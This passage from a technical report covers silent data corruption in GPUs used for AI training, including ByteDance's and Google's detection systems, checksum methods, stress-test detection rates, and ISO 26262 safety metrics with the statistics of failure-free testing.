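Many of the defects affected only certain operations. The first error appeared in matrix multiplication on four GPUs, in a mixture-of-experts operation on four and in attention on three. On the other 12 GPUs, it appeared in six other kinds of operation. The team tested the four GPUs with matrix errors using six number formats. Three failed with 32-bit numbers and three with 64-bit numbers, but all four gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16. All four would have passed a stress test that used only those two formats. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger, though four GPUs are too few to establish this.

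Some errors also depended on the input values. In a test of three GPUs using 32-bit numbers, two gave wrong results over the whole range of inputs, and the third did so only within certain bands. Its errors were smaller than 0.001, so later calculations could easily hide them.

Standard monitoring did not reveal the defective GPUs. Their temperatures, clock speeds and hardware error logs looked the same as those of healthy GPUs, and the number of errors that error-correcting codes (ECC) reported was unrelated to the number of silent errors.

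The team also measured how often each GPU failed when it repeated the workload that had triggered the alert. The rate ranged from 100% of replays down to 10^−6%, or one in 100 million. Running that workload a million times would have only a 1% chance of exposing a GPU at the bottom of this range.

### Replaying the job to find the GPU

A sudden jump in training loss can come from a software bug, unstable settings or a defective GPU. Engineers at ByteDance once started the same job ten times from the same saved state, and the loss jumped in six of the runs, at different steps. Most programming errors would cause a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

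Some software bugs are as irregular as chip defects. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on a thousand GPUs that raised an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days looking for the cause without finding it. It was a software timing bug that corrupted a few rows of a table when certain rare patterns of tokens appeared.

Deterministic replay can separate such cases. Engineers repeat the same calculation with the same inputs on different GPUs and compare the results bit by bit. Healthy GPUs give identical results, but only if they add numbers in the same order, because rounding makes the order matter. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of additions, the random numbers and the communication between GPUs. It also does this during normal training,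 which reduces training speed by less than 0.01%.

An earlier ByteDance system found a faulty machine by testing machines in groups. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system first replays the job on six groups of four neighbouring machines, and the group 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. It then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method works if only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical, and if the error recurs in both rounds.

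SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues developed, keeps the original model, data and order of calculation:

1. After an alert, it loads the latest saved state and divides the cluster into two halves, which process the same data.
2. Each half calculates hashes (short codes that depend on every bit) of the numbers that one stage of the model sends to the next. A mismatch points to a group of machines. If it is unclear which half is wrong, a third copy on spare machines decides.
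3. The operator removes the suspicious group, and training resumes on the remaining machines.
4. The suspicious group and a healthy one repeat the faulty step, and SDCHunter compares their results layer by layer. The first difference identifies the operation and the GPU.
5. Engineers replay the workload on that GPU many times to confirm the defect.

Hashing the result of every operation across the whole cluster would skip a stage, but it made training more than seven times slower. Detailed monitoring also made two defective GPUs fail less often, probably because it changed the timing of their work. The first comparison therefore covers only a few points in the model, which slows training by less than 4%. This comparison usually needs fewer than 100 steps, so the job can resume within an hour. A GPU that fails once in 100 million replays could easily pass such a short test.

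By mid-2026, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected 100% of confirmed cases, but these were largely cases that SDCHunter had found in the first place. In their fault-injection test, which is more informative, it detected 91% of the errors, compared with 16% for monitoring the loss.

Google also uses replay. According to *Gemini 2.5*, its system immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. This identifies a faulty TPU within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier training runs. About 94% of the repeats are false alarms, which is acceptable because each repeat reruns only one step. Google's system and SDCHunter both start only when something looks wrong, so neither will investigate an error that leaves the measurements normal.

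### Checking the arithmetic during training

AEGIS, a second ByteDance system, checks calculations continuously. Lei and colleagues report on 35 million GPU-hours of training, including jobs on around 10,000 GPUs. AEGIS detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%.

That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice Meta's rate for Llama 3. But Meta counted only interruptions, and 15 of these 18 incidents caused no visible failure. The three visible incidents amount to one per 12 million GPU-hours, less than a third of Meta's rate. Both comparisons rest on so few incidents that they are weak evidence of whose hardware is better.

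One of the checks is a checksum for matrix multiplication. Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row, and the rules of matrix algebra guarantee that

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

Take these two matrices and their product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&16\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\16&16\end{pmatrix}\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}257&261\\50&58\end{pmatrix}$$

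The rows of *AB* add up to 518 and 108. Adding up the rows of *B* first gives 6 and 32, and multiplying *A* by these sums gives 1 × 6 + 16 × 32 = 518 and 2 × 6 + 3 × 32 = 108, which match. If a fault changes the 58 in the second row of *AB* to 26, that row adds up to 76 instead of 108, and the mismatch reveals the error.

The second route takes little computation. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes *n*³ multiplications, but multiplying *A* by a single column takes only *n*². The check misses errors that cancel out, such as 52 and 56 in place of 50 and 58. It also can't detect a wrong number in *A* or *B* if both routes use it.

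Rounding makes the comparison harder. Training programs usually store results in bfloat16, which has only 8 significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. A healthy chip stores 257 as 256 and 261 as 260. The first row then adds up to 516, which differs from the checksum by 2 although nothing is wrong. If a fault turns 261 into 263, the chip stores 264 and the row adds up to 520. This also differs from the checksum by 2, so no threshold on the size of the difference can separate the faulty chip from the healthy one.

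AEGIS avoids this by adding up the row before the rounding. Matrix units already keep their running sums in a 32-bit format, where the healthy row gives exactly 518 and the faulty one 520. In tests, this method detected 98% of injected errors that were about as large as the normal 32-bit rounding differences. Checksums of the bfloat16 results detected none of these, and matched the 98% rate only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times as large.

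Attention has a similar property. The proportions in each row of the attention matrix *P* add up to 1. In the backward pass, the GPU multiplies the transpose of *P* by one set of gradients to get another, so each column must have the same total in both sets. An error in *P* will usually make these totals differ.

Rounding still causes small mismatches, so AEGIS adjusts its threshold to their usual size. When a mismatch exceeds the threshold, AEGIS saves the inputs it needs, repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports an error only if the bits differ.

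Another check adds even less overhead. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again for the backward pass. The two versions should be identical, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This check detected 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings detected the other six. However, ByteDance applied checksums to only a sample of calculations. Applying them to all the matrix multiplications slowed training by 2.35% on average.

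All the faulty GPUs made errors only some of the time. This may partly reflect the test method, since repeating a calculation can miss a consistent error.

On one of the faulty GPUs, wrong values appeared at regular intervals in the output matrix, and the team traced them to a single matrix unit. NVIDIA's circuit simulations had produced similar regular spacing, so at least one real defect behaves like the simulated ones. On another GPU, a bit of a stored number flipped in high-bandwidth memory, and ECC reported no error. Zheng and colleagues had ruled out ECC-protected memory as a source of the errors they studied, but it seems to be a possible, though uncommon, source.

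### How many defective GPUs do stress tests miss?

Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests, which run artificial workloads, miss over 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues cite Wan and colleagues, who say that NVIDIA's diagnostic suite detects about 70% of defective GPUs but give no sample size. In their own trial, Lei and colleagues found a much lower detection rate.

| Test | Reported by | Defective GPUs or machines | Share detected |
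|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's diagnostic suite | Wan and colleagues | Not given | 70% |
| Vendor's diagnostic tests | Lei and colleagues | 8 | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | Zheng and colleagues | 40 | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | Zheng and colleagues | 40 | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for revealing inputs | Zheng and colleagues | 40 | 37.5% |

The sample of 40 is an inference from the number of GPUs that SDCHunter had identified, and the percentages fit it exactly.

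The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the vendor's tests caught 70% of such machines, they would catch two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to how the machines were selected. ByteDance had stress-tested all its GPUs before using them for training, so the eight machines had already passed. If a test catches 70 of a fleet's 100 defective GPUs before deployment, running it again on the remaining 30 may catch very few.

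This explanation is convincing and probably applies to many of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs too. If so, the 70% describes GPUs that nobody has screened, and the lower figures describe GPUs that have already passed screening. The lower figures are therefore more useful to an operator deciding how far to trust a GPU after it passes a test.

The result can also depend on when the chip is tested. One of ByteDance's GPUs failed a diagnostic test because of a memory fault, then passed every test after a restart. A month later it was corrupting data again, and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault.

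Crash records can reveal some defects without any test. Google looks for processors on which one core causes most of the crashes. For instance, it suspects a core that accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes in 30 days, with at least five crashes in three or more different functions. Mitra and colleagues report that over 70% of the cores this rule flagged did corrupt data, and that fewer than 10% were false alarms. Meta says its crash-analysis system, Hardware Sentinel, outperforms testing-based methods by 41%. But when Zheng and colleagues tried Hardware Sentinel on GPUs, it detected only 17.5% of the defective ones. GPU defects often leave no trace in the logs until it is too late, so results from ordinary processors may not apply to GPUs.

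### Wear or manufacturing defects?

Zheng and colleagues attribute late failures to wear and explicitly reject manufacturing defects, the cause that Mitra and colleagues stress. ByteDance's evidence for wear is that new cases kept appearing for a year and that a GPU's error rate typically rose after its first error.

The dispute is partly about terminology, since Google would probably count many chips that degrade within a year as early-life failures. Ma and colleagues combine the two accounts, describing hidden defects that emerge under certain conditions or after enough stress.

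If a minority of chips leave the factory with a weakness, better burn-in could catch them, and the failure rate should fall as the weak ones are removed from service. If heavy use wears out sound chips, the failure rate should rise with age, and operators would have to keep testing GPUs or replace them earlier.

ByteDance's figures show weak signs of both patterns. If the percentages refer to the 23 GPUs, about six cases appeared in the first two months, two in the next four months and nine around the one-year mark. The early decline fits weak chips failing first, and the later rise fits wear. But the rise could also reflect a demanding new training job or closer monitoring that exposed old defects. To rule out these explanations, ByteDance would have to publish how many GPUs of each age were in service and how thoroughly it checked them.

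The AEGIS results lean slightly the other way. The system detected 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, and Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs. However, if the rate had stayed constant and the incidents were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten.

Neither company has published enough physical diagnoses to settle the matter.

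### What operators can't count

All these figures are lower limits, because an operator can count only the errors it detects. Lei and colleagues looked for cases that AEGIS had missed by repeating whole training tasks and reviewing unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check. Finding only one is encouraging, but a repeated task can also miss a GPU that seldom fails.

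False alarms are less of a problem when the system confirms each error by replay, but replay doesn't always identify the cause. A software bug once triggered AEGIS by writing data to the wrong place. AEGIS also gave 21 less certain warnings based on unusual checksum differences. Of these, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came from a single GPU in which offline tests found no fault.

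The samples are small, and some of them may overlap. SDCHunter identified 40 GPUs, AEGIS identified 13, and Zhou and colleagues report more than 21 SDC cases from OpGuard. All three systems ran at ByteDance, which used SDCHunter together with OpGuard, so adding up the numbers could count the same GPU twice. ByteDance also doesn't say how many healthy GPUs it monitored, so the share of defective GPUs can't be calculated from its data.

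A buyer can't use most of the results to choose a chip. Meta and Google name the hardware in their reports on Llama 3 and Gemini, but ByteDance doesn't name the models of its defective GPUs, and Mitra and colleagues label Google's platforms only by number. Temperature, workload and maintenance also differ between data centres, so even a named product might fail at a different rate elsewhere.

The operators collect the data, decide what counts as an incident and choose what to publish. Google also designs its own TPUs, and all the operators depend on their chip suppliers. Outside researchers can't examine the machines or the full logs.

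## What safety standards require and how much testing can show it

A data-centre operator can remove a defective chip after it has corrupted some results, but a chip that helps a car brake needs a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before anyone drives the car. The main standard for car electronics is ISO 26262, which sets numerical targets for random hardware failures.

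The current edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262) dates from 2018. The first part of the next edition was still a working draft in March 2026, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027. The draft exempts products already under development when the new edition is published, so the 2018 targets will probably matter for years.

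### How ISO 26262 counts failures

Engineers begin with a hazard, such as a car braking for no reason, and write a safety goal that rules it out. They give the goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, depending on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could cope. Airbags and antilock brakes typically need ASIL D, the strictest level.

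They then sort the possible random hardware faults:

- A **safe fault** can't violate the safety goal.
- A **single-point fault** violates the goal by itself, in a part that has no safety mechanism.
- A **residual fault** also violates the goal by itself. The part has a safety mechanism, but the mechanism misses this fault.
- A **multiple-point fault** does harm only in combination with another fault. It is latent if neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it. A broken error detector is a typical example.

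Each fault has a failure rate *λ*, in failures per billion hours (FIT). The standard uses these rates in three metrics. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total failure rate that can't violate the goal through one fault alone:

$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum(\lambda_{\text{single-point}} + \lambda_{\text{residual}})}{\sum \lambda}$$

The latent fault metric (LFM) looks at the remaining faults and gives the share that doesn't stay hidden:

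$$\text{LFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lambda_{\text{latent}}}{\sum(\lambda - \lambda_{\text{single-point}} - \lambda_{\text{residual}})}$$

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the rate at which hardware failures violate the safety goal. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* writes it as a sum:

$$\text{PMHF} = \lambda_{\text{single-point}} + \lambda_{\text{residual}} + \lambda_{\text{dual-point}}$$

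The last term covers pairs of faults that together cause harm. The 2018 edition gives more weight to the average probability of failure per hour, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018).

| Level | SPFM | LFM | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10 FIT |

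Latent faults need their own metric because they hardly affect the PMHF. Suppose a circuit and its error detector each fail at 100 FIT, and the car runs for 10,000 hours. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in that time. The chance that the detector fails first and the circuit later is about 1 in 2 million, or 0.05 FIT averaged over the 10,000 hours. A design whose detectors could all fail unnoticed might therefore still have a low PMHF.

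### A worked example

Texas Instruments (2021) publishes these metrics for the TCAN1167-Q1, a small chip that connects a car's computers to their network.

| | Permanent faults, silicon | Transient faults, silicon | Permanent faults, package | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related faults (FIT) | 8.13 | 1.20 | 9.74 | 19.08 |
| PMHF (FIT) | 2.49 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 3.67 |
| SPFM | 69.36% | 50.00% | 94.06% | 80.75% |

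The SPFM is calculated from the other two rows. For the whole chip, it is 1 − 3.67/19.08, or about 80.8%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The LFM is 90.37%.

The chip is well below the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D and meets the LFM target, but its SPFM is too low even for ASIL B. To reach the 99% SPFM required for ASIL D, it could have only 0.19 FIT of uncovered faults. A large processor could meet the SPFM target but exceed the FIT limit. If its faults added up to 5,000 FIT, 99% coverage would leave 50 FIT uncovered.

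The 10 FIT limit also applies to the whole safety function, including sensors, processors and brakes, so this small chip alone would use more than a third of it. Its low SPFM doesn't rule it out, because a carmaker can add checks outside the chip, such as a checksum on every message. Texas Instruments supplies a spreadsheet that recalculates the figures when customers enter their own diagnostics or change the assumed temperature, location or pattern of use.

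### How a chip maker builds the case

1. Engineers divide the chip into parts and estimate a base failure rate for each. Rates for permanent faults come from reliability data for similar parts, and rates for transient faults often come from beam tests.
2. For each part, they list the possible failures, the consequences and the safety mechanism that should respond. This list is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA).
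3. They estimate each mechanism's diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults it catches. If a block has a base rate of 50 FIT, half its faults are dangerous and the mechanism catches 98% of those, the residual rate is 50 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5 FIT.
4. They start with cautious estimates and refine them by fault analysis where necessary, as *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* recommends.
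5. They combine the parts into the three metrics. For the PMHF, they may draw a fault tree, a diagram that shows which faults, alone or together, lead to the hazard.

Fault injection supports the coverage figure in step 3. If engineers inject 300 randomly chosen dangerous faults and the mechanism catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of such faults. This result applies only to the kind of fault they injected. Nigh and colleagues found that stuck-at faults hardly ever behaved exactly like real defects, so the coverage of real defects could be higher or lower.

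The safety mechanisms need the same analysis, because they can fail too. A faulty error-correction circuit could corrupt a correct value and violate the safety goal directly, while a broken alarm does harm only if another fault occurs.

Duplicating processors is a common way to reach high coverage. In dual-core lockstep, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes the D45-SE, a lockstep processor by Andes Technology that an independent assessor certified to ASIL D in 2025. Tesla duplicated the whole chip in its driving computer. According to *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, two chips run the neural networks and exchange results to detect errors, and a separate safety system checks the final plan before the car acts on it. Comparing two copies can reveal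 an error but not which copy is wrong, so the system also needs a safe way to respond.

### Testing an AI accelerator against ASIL D

Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, looked for a way to protect a commercial accelerator with less overhead than full duplication. The Ethos-U55 comes in four sizes, with 32 to 256 multiply-and-add units. The team injected over two million transient faults into its RTL for each of three neural networks, two for images and one for speech. They counted a silent error only if it changed an image label or affected the accuracy of the speech recognition.

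To set a limit, they assumed that the accelerator was part of a larger chip such as Tesla's and gave it a share of the 10 FIT equal to its share of the area. (The 0.2 FIT limit in *FIdelity* came from the same kind of calculation.) They put the smallest version's share at 12%, which makes its limit 1.2 FIT. At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, the accelerator performs 12 million inferences an hour, so 1.2 FIT corresponds to one wrong answer in 10^16 inferences. (The paper prints the limit as 0.12 FIT, but its limits per inference match 1.2.)

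All four versions exceeded their ASIL D limits. The most vulnerable block was the one that controls the order in which data reach the multipliers. A block's size was a poor guide to its vulnerability, so the team compared several ways of protecting individual blocks:

| Protection | Extra area | Meets the ASIL D limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all blocks duplicated | About 100% | Yes |
| Flip-flops redesigned to resist particle strikes | About 60% | No, but close |
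| A mixture of the two | 38% or 53% | Yes |

The paper gives 38% in its summary but 53% in its detailed results. The mixture always duplicated the control block and the block that decodes the weights. In the largest version, five of the six blocks needed duplication, so the method may save less on bigger accelerators.

The evidence that the unprotected versions miss the limit is stronger than the evidence that the protected versions meet it. Tyagi and colleagues left out crashes and permanent faults, and including them would only make the unprotected versions worse. The protected versions would have to meet the limit with these failures included, and the team calculated their error rates with a statistical model instead of injecting faults into each design. The 12% share also looks too high. Tesla's chip has an array of 9,216 multiply-and-add units, so an accelerator with 32 would probably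 take up far less than 12% of its area. A smaller share would mean a stricter limit, which the protected versions might miss.

The ranking of the blocks also differed between networks, so protection designed around a few networks may be insufficient for others. Silent errors were on average 3.3 times less frequent with a 7-nanometre process than with a 16-nanometre one.

### What the hardware metrics leave out

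The three metrics cover random hardware failures. Design bugs have no random failure rate, so ISO 26262 instead sets requirements for how engineers develop and verify the design and for the tools they use.

Factory defects also fit the metrics poorly. If one accelerator in a thousand were defective and made errors at the median rate Google measured on its defective accelerators, the average across all accelerators, including the sound ones, would be about 900 wrong results per billion hours. A few defective chips could therefore add a lot to the average error rate, though this figure isn't directly comparable with a 10 FIT limit because safety mechanisms might catch many of the errors and others might be harmless.

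A neural network can also fail to recognise a pedestrian when the chip works perfectly. ISO 21448, often called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers such failures, including those caused by ambiguous sensor data or an uncertain model. A third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks and requires engineers to analyse threats. A failure rate is of little use for assessing attacks, because an attacker chooses when and where an error occurs. Andreasyan and colleagues argue that developers of self-driving cars have to satisfy all three standards together.

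ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, covers three causes of unsafe behaviour in a car's AI components: inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The same safety case therefore covers both misread images and faulty multipliers. The document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks.

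A draft from August 2024 has sections on training data, system architecture, and the design of metrics and thresholds. The section on metrics and thresholds suggests that developers set their own limits for a model's errors instead of following a common figure like 10 FIT. The document is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. By February 2026, ISO had already marked it for revision.

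### What a test without failures can show

The Ethos-U55 team calculated an error rate of one in 10^16 by multiplying the rate of bit flips by the probability that a flip causes an error. They did not observe this rate directly. To confirm such a rate by observation, engineers would have to run chips and wait for failures.

Suppose the chips run for a total of *T* hours without a failure. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of this result is *e*^(−*λT*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

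$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

A test without failures would have been even less likely at any higher rate. For 10 FIT, or 10^−8 failures per hour, *T* is 3/10^−8, or 300 million device-hours. Testing would take 34 years with 1,000 chips and more than three years with 10,000. If one chip fails during the test, *T* rises to about 470 million device-hours.

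A chip that only just meets the 10 FIT limit has a 5% chance of completing this test without a failure, because three failures would be expected in 300 million hours. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 0.35 FIT.

Even the largest training runs are too short to show that a chip meets the required failure rate. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, or roughly 21 million GPU-hours. Even if no silent errors had occurred, the upper bound on their rate would have been about 145 FIT. This calculation also assumes that every silent error would be detected, which is unrealistic unless the test checks every result.

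Engineers can shorten a test by making failures more frequent. Nineteen minutes in the ChipIR neutron beam are equivalent to 300 million hours of natural exposure, but only for failures that neutrons cause.

The same rule applies to the share of defective chips. If a perfect test finds no defects in *n* randomly chosen chips, the upper bound on that share is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 100 chips per million are defective, the manufacturer would have to test about 30,000 chips and find no defects.

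Finding the defect in a particular chip can be even harder. The rarest defect that Zheng and colleagues measured at ByteDance appeared once in 100 million replays of the workload. The probability of missing it in *n* replays is (1 − 10^−8)^*n*, which falls to 5% after about 300 million replays. At one second each, those replays would take nine and a half years. More GPUs wouldn't help, because the replays have to run on the defective one. For random failures, by contrast, the 300 million hours can be split across 10,000 chips, since each is equally likely to fail.

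A claim of 10 FIT therefore depends mainly on the calculation in the safety case, whose accuracy depends on the base rates and coverage estimates. Tests can check those inputs separately and can reveal that the calculation is badly wrong, but a few months of testing without failures can't confirm the 10 FIT figure.

### Guidance for data centres

Data-centre chips have no equivalent of the ASIL D targets. The main joint effort is at the Open Compute Project (OCP), where Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Arm formed a group on the resilience of server components. The group aims to raise awareness of silent data corruption (SDC), find its causes and fund academic research (Parthasarathy, 2024, *Computing's Hidden Menace*). Its first call attracted 19 proposals, and *Resilient AI* (Rabinovitsj) lists six awards.

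In 2025, OCP published a white paper, *Silent Data Corruption in AI*, which includes a section on open research questions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* summarises the white paper's account of what makes SDC more likely, including smaller transistors, tighter voltage and timing margins, and wear. The article promotes a chip-monitoring product by proteanTecs, so its conclusion that existing methods are insufficient may reflect the company's interests, although ByteDance's and Google's results also suggest this.

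OCP's shared terms, such as its distinction between corrected, detected and silent errors, make it easier to compare results from different companies. But OCP is an industry group and can't make companies follow its white paper. Rabinovitsj also mentions an OCP "Server Resilience Spec", but such a specification would normally bind a supplier only if a customer wrote it into a contract.

Carmakers commonly require their suppliers to meet ISO 26262, although it isn't a law, and independent assessors certify products against it. Data-centre operators could in principle demand a maximum rate of silent data corruption (SDC) in the same way. But SIGARCH's blog Computer Architecture Today points out that nobody has reliable bounds on the actual rate. SDC has many causes, and how much each contributes varies over time and from place to place. Without such bounds, a buyer can't easily decide how much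 protection is worth paying for.
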